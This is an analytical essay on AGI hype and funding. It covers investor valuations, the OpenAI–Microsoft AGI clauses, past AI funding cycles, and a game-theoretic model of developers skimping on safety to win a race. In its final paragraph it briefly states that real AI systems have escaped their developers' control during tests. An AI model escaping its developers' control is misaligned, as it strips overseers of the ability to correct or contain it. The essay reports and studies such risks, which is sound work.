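A popular story sometimes comes true because people act on it. In 1997 investors took a crisis in Thailand as a sign of trouble elsewhere in Asia, pulled their money out of countries such as South Korea, and caused the trouble they had feared. But enthusiasm can't make a machine work. According to SASE's *Featured Panel*, a conference summary of Beckert's 2016 book, shared images of the future matter because they free people from doubt and let them coordinate, even if the images turn out to be wrong. Money can also disappear suddenly. Beckert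 thinks crises often begin when people reinterpret facts they already knew.

### A $32 billion company with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, soon after he left OpenAI. They said the company would do nothing else until it had built its first product, a safe superintelligence. They wrote that their business model would keep the work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", which closely matches van Lente's idea of protected funding.

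Investors put $1 billion into the company that September, reportedly at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. The company had about 20 employees at the time, and outsiders had seen neither a product nor a published result.

A simple calculation shows what investors had to believe. Suppose that the company will either be worth a large sum in ten years or worth nothing. Its price today should then be

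price = p × V / (1 + r)^10

where p is the chance of success, V is the company's value if it succeeds, and r is the yearly return that investors demand. The table gives the value of p that justifies a price of $32 billion.

| Yearly return demanded | If success is worth $2 trillion | If success is worth $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 22% | 4.4% |

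The required chance of success ranges from under 1 per cent to 22 per cent, and investors in 2025 could not have known from any evidence which figure was right. They could reasonably rely on Sutskever's record, since he had helped to create much of modern deep learning. They also had some protection if the plan failed, because other companies wanted the staff. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025 and then hired Gross away.

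In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his company might release something before superintelligence after all, partly because superintelligence could take a long time and partly because people ought to see powerful AI at work. Investors could see this as sensible flexibility or as the start of a retreat from the original plan.

Most of the money goes to companies much larger than Safe Superintelligence. Crunchbase, which tracks start-ups, counted about $300 billion of venture investment worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. AI companies received $242 billion of it, or about 80 per cent, up from 55 per cent a year earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the driverless-taxi company Waymo together raised $188 billion, and without those four, AI's share was just under half.

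Start-ups outside AI haven't obviously suffered. They received about $58 billion, slightly more than in the same quarter of 2025, so AI's share rose because investors put in more money overall. Not all AI investment depends on AGI. Investors in a fund that backs invoicing software for dentists only have to believe that AI is a useful general-purpose technology.

### AGI in place of a business model

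In 2019 a journalist asked Sam Altman how OpenAI would make money. Altman replied that he had no idea, and that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, "we will ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". The audience laughed, but he said he meant it. The technology journalist Merchant describes this exchange at the start of a December 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. He argues that the promise of AGI took the place of a business model at OpenAI, and later helped the company recruit staff and win corporate customers.

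Merchant points out that the search for money shaped the field's vocabulary from the start. The computer scientist John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" when he was trying to get money for a summer study in 1956. Merchant suggests that by the 2010s the term had become too familiar to excite investors, and that "AGI" gave them something new.

The institute goes further and calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a future machine will solve every problem, almost any sacrifice now can seem justified. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, who dismissed worries about data centres' energy use. He said that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change, so AI is the better hope. The institute argues that earlier technology companies at least had to explain how their product would solve a problem, whereas AGI's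 promoters can leave that to the AGI.

Schmidt's argument has some merit, because a machine that sped up research into clean energy could prevent more carbon emissions than it caused. But anyone who uses the argument should estimate how likely the machine is, when it will arrive and how much carbon data centres will emit in the meantime, because without those estimates the argument would justify any amount of pollution.

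### Can a promise be too distant to fail?

Most hype is short-lived because it is soon tested. A company that promises a revolutionary television, for example, has to ship one, and buyers then find out whether it is any good. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI avoid this test. He defines deep hype as long-term overpromising about a transformation of civilisation, set so far in an undefined future that nobody can check it now. Unlike ordinary hype, which pushes people to act before an opportunity passes, deep hype keeps the opportunity open for years.

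He names nine kinds of uncertainty that keep it open. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people will use it for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. Promoters can use one uncertainty to answer criticism about another. If a critic says that a new model isn't AGI, a promoter can reply that AGI is still coming. If the critic then says AGI is late, the promoter can point out that nobody agreed on what it was.

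Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can be hard to prove wrong. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean 2030 or the mid-2030s. A month later Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so almost no outcome could prove him wrong. In 2011 Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, gave a more precise forecast of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, but neither result alone could prove it wrong because it treats both as equally likely.

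Some of these promises can be checked, so Belsunces Gonçalves goes too far when he calls them nearly impossible to verify. OpenAI's aim of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 has a date and a fairly clear meaning, so people will be able to tell whether the company has met it. Altman also predicted in January 2025 that AI agents would soon join the workforce, and data on jobs and company spending already provide some evidence about that. Deep hype is therefore a poor description of promises about what software will do in two years, though it suits promises about abundance and colonising the galaxy.

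He also treats warnings of extinction as part of the hype, because they make the technology sound powerful and its builders sound responsible. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, similarly asks why pessimistic stories about AI have spread so well. Alarming stories clearly attract attention, but a warning can help a company and still be correct, so who benefits from it is little evidence of whether AI is dangerous. If hopeful statements, fearful statements, short timelines and long ones all count as deep hype, it is also hard to know what evidence would count against the theory.

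His history is doubtful too. He says that scientists developed AI with public money, whereas AGI came from speculative thought and financial interests. But Merchant notes that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s already meant a general machine when they said "AI", so the ambition long predates the venture capital that now funds it.

### Which criticisms has growth answered?

One reply to these critics is that the technology has improved and people are paying for it. When Merchant wrote his report, OpenAI expected annualised revenue of $3.4 billion, and Anthropic expected $850 million for 2024. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 19 times what it had expected for all of 2024.

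AI models have also become more capable. In 2025 the AI Now Institute mentioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as one of the tests that laboratories use to suggest they are near AGI. In July that year, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its hardest tier. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026.

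These figures answer some of the criticisms much better than others.

| Criticism | What has happened since | Does growth answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies have no business model | Sales have grown many times over | Mostly, though the companies have yet to show lasting profits |
| AGI hype brings no tangible progress | Models do work that they could not do in 2024 | Yes |
| Current methods won't lead to AGI | Models have improved very quickly, partly through new training methods | It weakens the criticism without settling it |
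| Nobody agrees what AGI is | Companies still use different definitions | No |
| Promises of AGI excuse present costs and private power | Spending and the companies' influence have both grown | No, and growth may make it more pressing |

Many researchers shared the third criticism. The institute cites a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 researchers, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They may still be right, because answering closed mathematical questions isn't the same as doing most intellectual work. The institute made that objection to FrontierMath before any model did well on it, so it didn't invent the objection to dismiss good results.

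AI companies earn revenue from products such as programming tools, which customers buy whether or not they believe in AGI. This undermines the claim that the promise of AGI is a substitute for having something to sell. But it doesn't show that the promise is true, since the money it attracted could have paid for a very good programming tool and nothing more, an outcome that van Lente's cycle allows for.

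### When a contract has to define AGI

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI" technologies. OpenAI later explained that its nonprofit's board would decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's rights would not extend to it. The aim was to keep the most powerful system out of an investor's hands, but the terms also meant that OpenAI could end many of Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had reached a vaguely defined goal.

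The companies reportedly agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes it as a requirement that OpenAI's technology generate $100 billion in profits before anyone could declare AGI. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it isn't a measure of intelligence. Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mainly from advertising, and its search engine is not considered an AGI. A machine that cured cancer could fail the test if its owner gave the cure away.

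The terms have changed twice since then.

| Date | How the companies would establish AGI | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI decides, later through its board | Microsoft's rights don't cover AGI |
| 2023, as reported | The technology can generate about $100 billion in profits | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and independent experts verify it | OpenAI stops sharing revenue with Microsoft, which keeps its rights to the models until 2032 |
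| April 2026 | They no longer need to | The revenue share runs until 2030 and Microsoft's licence until 2032, whatever the technology can do |

The October 2025 version of the agreement gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposite interests. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, or $4 billion a year on revenue of $20 billion. Convincing the expert panel two years earlier that it had reached AGI could therefore have saved OpenAI $8 billion, or more if sales kept growing. Microsoft would have gained the same amount from a two-year delay. Fletcher and Khan suggest that a threshold of this kind may reward delay and vagueness about what a model can do. That was true for Microsoft, but OpenAI would have had a strong financial reason to announce AGI as soon as a panel might accept the claim.

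In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the definition of AGI with fixed dates. This is a problem for Belsunces Gonçalves' argument that conceptual ambiguity benefits investors. Ambiguity may help a company raise money, but an investor who has already paid wants to know what it owns. Billions of dollars a year were at stake, and neither company seems to have wanted its share to depend on the meaning of AGI.

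### Who can still work at the frontier?

University scientists find it nearly impossible to follow an agenda of ever larger models. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that the share of the largest AI models built by companies rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. They also found that the share of new AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry rose from about 21 per cent in 2004 to about 70 per cent in 2020.

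According to Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, companies still produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024 and more than 90 per cent in 2025. The list of notable models favours big and famous systems, so it understates what universities contribute. The index's 2025 edition found that universities still produced more of the most cited papers than any other kind of institution. But university researchers can study a frontier model closely only if a company lets them or publishes the model's weights.

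Computing power explains much of the difference. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful supercomputer, opened in Bristol in July 2025 with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, which researchers across the country share. By then, Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 chips at one site in Memphis, roughly 37 times as many. A doctoral student with eight chips can still do excellent research on small models, how to test AI or the theory of learning, but she can't find out whether an idea works at the largest scale, which is what frontier laboratories most want to know.

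High pay also draws researchers to AI companies. In 2025 Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had recently left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington, about $250 million over four years, according to the New York Times. One year of that pay would cover the salaries of about 400 professors at $150,000 each. Very few researchers get such offers, and the ordinary gap between university and company salaries probably draws more people out of universities. Still, students in the field hear about an offer that large and come to see AI companies as the place where the promised future will be built.

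Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* that when AI professors left for industry, graduates of their universities went on to start fewer AI companies. Companies that hire the best teachers may therefore reduce the supply of people they will want later. But researchers who move to a frontier laboratory get chips, data and colleagues they would otherwise lack, and some of their discoveries reach far more people than an academic paper would.

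### Has research become narrower?

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos measured how varied the topics were in AI preprints, papers that researchers post online before formal review, and compared companies with universities. Variety had stopped growing in the years before the study. Companies worked on a smaller range of topics than universities, concentrated on deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing, and did less work on health applications and the social effects of AI. Company papers were also more influential, so the companies' choices of topic were likely to spread.

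That finding predates ChatGPT, and it doesn't show that researchers chose badly. Deep learning was beating the alternatives, and a field should put more people on a method that works. The danger is that everyone reaches the method's limits at the same time, when few people still know how to do anything else. Deep learning itself survived an unfashionable period partly because of patient public support. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research backed a small programme under Geoffrey Hinton when most of the field had little interest in neural networks. A funder that had backed only the methods popular that year would have delayed the present boom.

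High expectations for AI can also bring in money for researchers who reject the dominant approach. Yann LeCun, who thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, left Meta and raised about $1 billion in early 2026 for a company that builds models of the physical world. He could hardly have raised that much for an unproven method if investors hadn't already been excited about AI. But OpenAI raised more than a hundred times as much in the same quarter. Money for AGI seems to let people try more methods, while concentrating most of the effort on one.

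### Public and charitable money

Governments pay for research that companies neglect, but expectations about AI also influence what they pay for. The Trump administration's budget request for 2026 would have cut the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, by more than half while largely sparing its work on AI. Congress refused and cut the foundation's budget only slightly. The administration had other reasons for wanting to spend less, so faith in AI alone doesn't explain the request. Still, the request makes one of the AI Now Institute's worries more concrete, which is that politicians may see less need to pay scientists if they come to believe that AGI will make the discoveries.

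Fear of AI has also created funding reserved for safety research. This research makes no product and often studies machines that don't exist yet, so donors pay for it only if they find the danger plausible. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, hoping to influence how it handled safety, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. A charity worried about advanced AI thus helped fund one of the companies that built it. The grant was small compared with Microsoft's later investment, and OpenAI would very likely have grown without it.

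Funding for safety has remained small by the industry's standards. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research, less than a sixth of Deitke's reported pay package. In July Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners started a £15 million fund for research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's nonprofit has promised far more, $25 billion for health and for protection against the risks of AI, but it set no timetable. Much of the nonprofit's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so the money for making AGI safe could shrink if expectations of AGI collapsed.

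The AI Now Institute thinks that talk of existential risk crowds out discussion of the harm AI already does. Safety gets so little of the total research money that it is hard to believe it crowds out funding for other research. Talk of existential risk more plausibly crowds out attention, since a parliamentary committee that spends its limited hours on extinction will have fewer left for problems like faulty welfare software.

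### Should the whole field aim at AGI?

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues from universities and industry argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that pursuing AGI creates six traps. People who use the word seem to agree when they don't, and an undefined goal encourages bad science because no experiment can show how close it is. Calling the goal technical hides choices about whose interests it serves. Researchers may adopt it because it attracts money, whatever its merits, and may put off deciding what "general" means until the decision is hard to change. Pursuing a single goal can also exclude communities and disciplines that would have chosen a different one.

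They recommend that researchers state specific goals, accept that several may be worthwhile, and involve more kinds of people in choosing them. For example, a team could promise a system that reads chest X-rays as accurately as a panel of radiologists, at hospitals not in its training data, instead of promising general intelligence. It would then be obvious if the team failed, and patients and doctors could say beforehand whether they wanted such a system.

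One argument for a shared goal is that it helps researchers coordinate, since people who work on language, vision and robots have little reason to combine their results unless they are aiming at something larger. A distant goal can also sustain a difficult project through years without results, as Beckert says imagined futures do. Even a vague goal can be useful. Medical researchers have spent decades trying to cure cancer, which is many diseases with no single cure, and they have saved many lives along the way.

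AGI, however, has no measure as widely accepted as the share of cancer patients alive after five years. Researchers have proposed several ways to define or measure it. Legg and the mathematician Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. François Chollet argued in 2019 that researchers should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, because a developer can get a high score on a known task by using enough training data. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that rate performance and generality separately. Fletcher and Khan find these research definitions more useful than the companies' own, though they think the question of which tasks should count remains unresolved.

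DeepMind's protein work gives some support to both sides. The company's founding goal of general intelligence attracted the people and money it needed, but the team that predicted protein structures had a much narrower target. It entered a regular contest in which outside scientists compared each prediction with a structure that laboratories had measured but not yet published, so everyone could see when the method worked.

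## What happened when earlier promises about AI attracted large sums?

From the 1950s, American military agencies funded research that promised a thinking machine. Several governments did so again in the 1980s, when companies were also buying software meant to capture what their best employees knew. Researchers never delivered the promised machines on time, though much of what they built proved useful.

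### A chess champion within ten years

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions, told a meeting of operations researchers that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He based his predictions on recent programs and the speed of research, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon and Allen Newell had helped write one of those programs, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from a famous work of mathematical logic.

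In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell published several predictions about AI, including that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, about thirty years later than predicted. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the mathematician Richard Bellman responded to the predictions by calling it "irresponsible" to talk of machines that think, learn and create without defining those words. Critics of AGI make much the same complaint today.

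In 1955 John McCarthy, Claude Shannon and two colleagues proposed that ten people spend a summer at Dartmouth College working on machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems within two months. The Rockefeller Foundation gave them $7,500, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

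Larger sums came from the armed forces. The Air Force and the Navy paid for most of Simon and Newell's early work. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), set up an office for computing. The agency provided most of America's support for AI into the 1990s. One project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. J. C. R. Licklider, who headed the office, justified the spending as a way to improve military command systems, but researchers could largely work on what they liked. IBM had been enthusiastic about AI early on, but an internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for it.

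### Translating Russian by machine

The Pentagon, the CIA and the National Science Foundation wanted machine translation so they could read Russian documents. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed a program that could translate a few selected sentences. By 1966 the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects, more than it spent on all translation in a year, according to the National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter from the report of the advisory committee ALPAC. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks the true figure was nearer $12 million or $13 million. Much of the money went on computer equipment, and the total included $59,000 for the committee itself.

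ALPAC decided at the outset to judge machine translation by its practical value. It found no shortage of human translators. One agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee also ran an experiment on quality and concluded that people took about twice as long to read unedited machine output as a good human translation. Machine translation saved money once per document but slowed every reader, so human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Editing the output removed most of the machine's advantage. The Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver an edited document, while outside translators took at least 65.

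Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor. But he thinks ALPAC was unfair to compare general-purpose systems, some still experimental, with the 1954 demonstration, which its builders had designed for a small set of sentences. Even so, the comparison shows that a good demonstration can be misleading.

After ALPAC's report, the American government largely stopped funding machine translation for about twenty years. A few projects carried on, while others had closed before the committee reported. The research produced better programming techniques and changed linguistics. When computers parsed ordinary sentences, they found so many possible readings that linguists had to give up the belief that most sentences have only one grammatical structure. Hutchins's *Machine Translation* recounts how researchers revived the field in the 1980s with new methods.

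### A mathematician's verdict

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, so it asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. He spent about two months on it and consulted dozens of people, including I. J. Good. His survey appeared with replies from other scientists in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). Lighthill saw respectable, if disappointing, progress in automation and in computer models of the brain. He was much harsher about general-purpose robots, which were supposed to connect the two fields but could do little more than stack blocks on a table.

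Lighthill's main technical explanation was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at every step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and 10 billion sequences of ten. A computer a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further. Lighthill thought programs avoided this problem only when people filled them with knowledge about one narrow subject. He gave DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from chemical data, as an example. He also noted that respected scientists were still writing to him in 1972 about machines that might be more intelligent than people by 2000.

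Britain's academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The Lighthill report was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that the research council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. These motives help explain why he criticised robots so harshly, but they don't invalidate his argument about the combinatorial explosion.

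American researchers were already under pressure to produce something useful. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon's basic research to work with a direct and apparent military use. Lighthill's report then prompted the Pentagon to review its own AI programme, and DARPA moved money from robotics to projects with a military purpose. How far total funding fell is less clear. The National Research Council says the leading universities lost little money when DARPA first tightened its control, but had to write more reports. *AI winter*, an archived encyclopedia article, lists general cuts to academic AI in 1973 and 1974.

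Some of the most valuable results of this period were tools that researchers made for themselves. McCarthy developed the programming language LISP for work on reasoning. To run it well, programmers needed computers to manage memory automatically, and this idea later influenced mainstream languages such as Java.

### Governments try again

Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on a programme called Strategic Computing. The five companies that spend the most on data centres planned to spend that much every 12 hours in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. DARPA wanted machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). It also promised the armed forces three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing battles at sea.

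Fear of Japan helped to sell the programme. The Japanese government had started its own project, the Fifth Generation, and American officials worried that the United States would lose its lead in computers that mattered for defence. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, linked his staff's technical plans to President Reagan's military build-up and to concern in Congress about Japanese competition. Many people who worked on the programme justified it differently, saying that better chips and new computer designs had finally made machine intelligence possible. Roland and Shiman find some truth in both explanations. But fear of Japan would have been just as good an argument for the spending even if the technology hadn't been ready.

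British views on AI were also changing. In September 1982 the research council held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" and accepted findings that became part of the government's Alvey programme. Agar notes that the computer scientist Roger Needham, who had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a report in October 1982 that recommended, among other things, a significant upgrade of AI research at Edinburgh.

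US federal spending on AI, including the Strategic Computing programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. About 60 per cent of the Strategic Computing money went to industry, much of it to established defence contractors. The contractors struggled to meet the milestones of the main projects, either because the AI didn't work well enough or because they couldn't fit it into larger systems.

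Strategic Computing never produced machine intelligence. *AI winter* says that new AI spending under the programme ended in 1988, and that the original goals of Japan's Fifth Generation project quietly disappeared in the 1990s. DARPA's managers kept the parts of their programme that worked, renamed it "high performance computing", and replaced the goal of machine intelligence with "grand challenges" such as modelling the weather. Funding for computers therefore continued after the goal that had justified it failed.

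The goal was also vague enough for people to disagree about whether the programme had reached it. Roland and Shiman found that even DARPA veterans disagreed about what the programme was for and what it had achieved. The two historians were in a good position to know, because DARPA had commissioned their book. The agency later withdrew its support because the official in charge thought that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use a critical one against it.

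### Expert systems and their customers

Expert systems were the first AI products that many companies bought. An expert system applies rules that programmers have collected from specialists, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this infection". Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, used one called XCON to work out which parts a customer's computer needed. Researchers at Stanford University worked from 1972 to 1980 on MYCIN, which helped doctors diagnose blood infections. They kept its medical rules separate from the software that applied them, so other people could replace those rules with ones about another subject.

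Expert systems were promoted as a way for companies to keep the knowledge of skilled employees who were about to retire or lose their jobs. Corporations paid for the systems out of their own budgets, and Strategic Computing encouraged venture capitalists to back start-ups in the field.

Many buyers reported substantial returns. Others found their systems "brittle", as McCarthy had warned, because a small change in knowledge or working practice could make the rules useless. A bank's rules for approving loans might give bad advice after a change in tax law. The National Research Council thinks the name "expert systems" made matters worse because it led people to expect an expert. Some users began to say "knowledge-based systems" instead.

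The crash came first in hardware. Several companies made expensive computers designed to run LISP, and the market for them collapsed in 1987 as ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems and others improved. Customers could still run expert systems on cheaper machines, so the collapse did not show that the software was worthless. But growing doubts about the software also held back sales.

Expert systems outlived the boom. A 1997 review estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone systems were in use and that the North American market was worth about $250 million. Other AI methods from the period became unnoticed parts of ordinary products. The assistant in Microsoft's Office 97, for example, used probabilities to guess when someone needed help. Because AI often succeeded in this way, the public record probably understates its success.

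### How accurate have predictions of AI been?

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) studied the record of AI forecasts more systematically in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They used a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, which two researchers had collected by searching the online literature. Ninety-five of these gave a timeline for AI, and Armstrong and his colleagues reduced each timeline to a single median date for human-level AI so that they could compare them.

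The predicted dates varied widely and showed no sign of converging. Excluding the few beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. More than a third of forecasters expected AI 15 to 25 years after they were writing, so forecasts made decades apart contradicted each other. Forecasts that had already failed followed the same pattern.

These results fit what psychologists know about expert judgement. Experts do well when they get quick feedback, as chess players do when they lose a piece. A researcher who predicts AGI in twenty years gets no feedback until it is too late to learn from it. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish between goals that need only more work and goals that need new ideas. People can often predict how long it will take to build something they understand, but not when a mathematician will solve a problem that no one has managed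 to solve before.

Qualifications don't make it much easier to pick the right forecaster. The Dartmouth scientists were as expert as anyone could be in 1955, and they made a careful plan. One of them, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed a leading computer, the IBM 701. It had about 9 kilobytes of memory, so their confidence implied that most of what the human brain does is unnecessary for intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, was far more accurate. In 1965 he described a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. But his success doesn't mean that outsiders are generally better forecasters, and nothing in the database suggests that they are.

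The database includes only people who published a date, whose views may differ from those of colleagues who didn't, and it stops in 2012, before most of the progress behind today's models. A poor record is a reason to distrust predicted dates in general, including distant ones, so it does not show that AI will take longer than people now expect.

### Is this time different?

The table compares the earlier episodes with the present boom.

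| | Earlier episodes | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | The United States feared Japan's lead in computers | American companies and officials fear one another and China |
| Goal | "Machine intelligence", with no agreed test | AGI or superintelligence, with competing definitions |
| Money | Mostly public, except for expert systems | Mostly private |
| Customers | Few outside government before expert systems | Companies and consumers pay tens of billions of dollars a year |
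| Evidence of ability | Demonstrations and narrow programs | Many benchmarks and wide everyday use |

Rivalry and vague goals help a promise attract money, as van Lente's account suggests, but they do so whether or not the technology works, so they are weaker warning signs than they seem. Rivalry with the Soviet Union also led the United States to fund the Apollo programme, which put people on the moon. The National Research Council draws a more useful distinction, which is that Apollo's engineers were mostly applying established science, while DARPA's plan for Strategic Computing required fundamental advances that nobody had yet made. For AGI, the equivalent question is whether developers mainly need more chips and better engineering, or ideas they don't have.

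Private money and paying customers are only partly reassuring, because expert systems had both. But Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 65 times the North American market for expert systems in the late 1990s, or roughly 30 times after adjusting for inflation. Sales on that scale make it very unlikely that the products are useless. They are much weaker evidence that customers will pay enough to cover what developers have promised to spend on computing power. The makers of LISP machines also had customers, until cheaper computers could do the same work. Chris Wood's warning about cheap Chinese models describes a similar danger.

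Private funding is also harder for any one critic to stop. In 1966 a single committee could persuade the American government to give up on machine translation. No committee has that power over today's investors, though those investors could all lose confidence at once.

The strongest reason to think this time is different is that language models avoid a technical obstacle Lighthill described. He argued that programs worked only when people supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, and brittle expert systems later seemed to prove him right. A language model learns from text on nearly every subject, and nobody has to write its rules by hand. Other obstacles could remain. Today's models could still prove much better at tasks with clear answers than at the rest of people's work, just as the Georgetown program was better at translating the sentences chosen for it than at translating Russian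 scientific writing.

Three episodes are too few to settle the question, and they were also connected. Some of the same agencies funded them, and Lighthill's criticism of British research affected American funding. People remember these episodes because they ended in disappointment, so they are a poor sample of all the technologies that have attracted large sums based on promises.

Earlier forecasters often predicted correctly what machines would eventually do but were wrong about when. Computers now play chess better than any person and translate Russian well enough for most readers. A delay of thirty years or more would ruin a company that had borrowed money to build data centres, but it would matter much less to the claim that AI is the most important invention of the century, because that claim covers the period up to 2100.

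## How do expectations change competition between developers?

AI developers have a strong reason to hurry if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that the first of them to automate AI research could then pull so far ahead that nobody would catch up. If that happened, the others would lose far more than most companies do when they release a product a few months after a rival. A carmaker that is late with a new electric model loses some sales, but people still buy its cars.

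Suppose two developers are equally likely to finish first, and either could raise its chance from 50 to 60 per cent by skipping a month of safety testing. If they expect the winner to earn $60 billion and the loser $40 billion, skipping the month is worth a tenth of the difference, or $2 billion. If they expect the winner to earn $1 trillion and the loser nothing, it is worth $100 billion. But if both skip the month, each has a 50 per cent chance again and neither has done that month of testing.

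### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents a short mathematical model of this kind of rivalry. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

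A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it dislikes losing. The value of e ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team that expects the loser to still have a good business has a low e, while one that expects the winner to take everything has a high e.

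Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ (delta) be the leader's advantage. To overtake a leader with safety s, the other team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then succeeds with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the other team values that success at 1 − e. The second team is content to lose as long as

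s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, that level is 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.6, its rival could win with safety of about 0.4, for a payoff of about 0.4 rather than the 0.3 it would get from losing. With the same technology and lead but an e of only 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and the risk is zero, because the teams mind losing less.

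Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table gives results from their formulas for teams with an enmity (e) of 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
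| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams have a reason to take risks if they know they are weak, or if they know they are nearly equal to a rival. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' have no such reason, so they are the safest. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because a weak team is less likely to win.

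The model leaves out a lot, so these percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, the race happens once, nobody can make a binding agreement, and all the teams dislike losing equally. Only the winner can cause a disaster, although real systems have already escaped their developers' control during tests. Precautions only slow a team down, whereas real customers might pay more for a reliable product.

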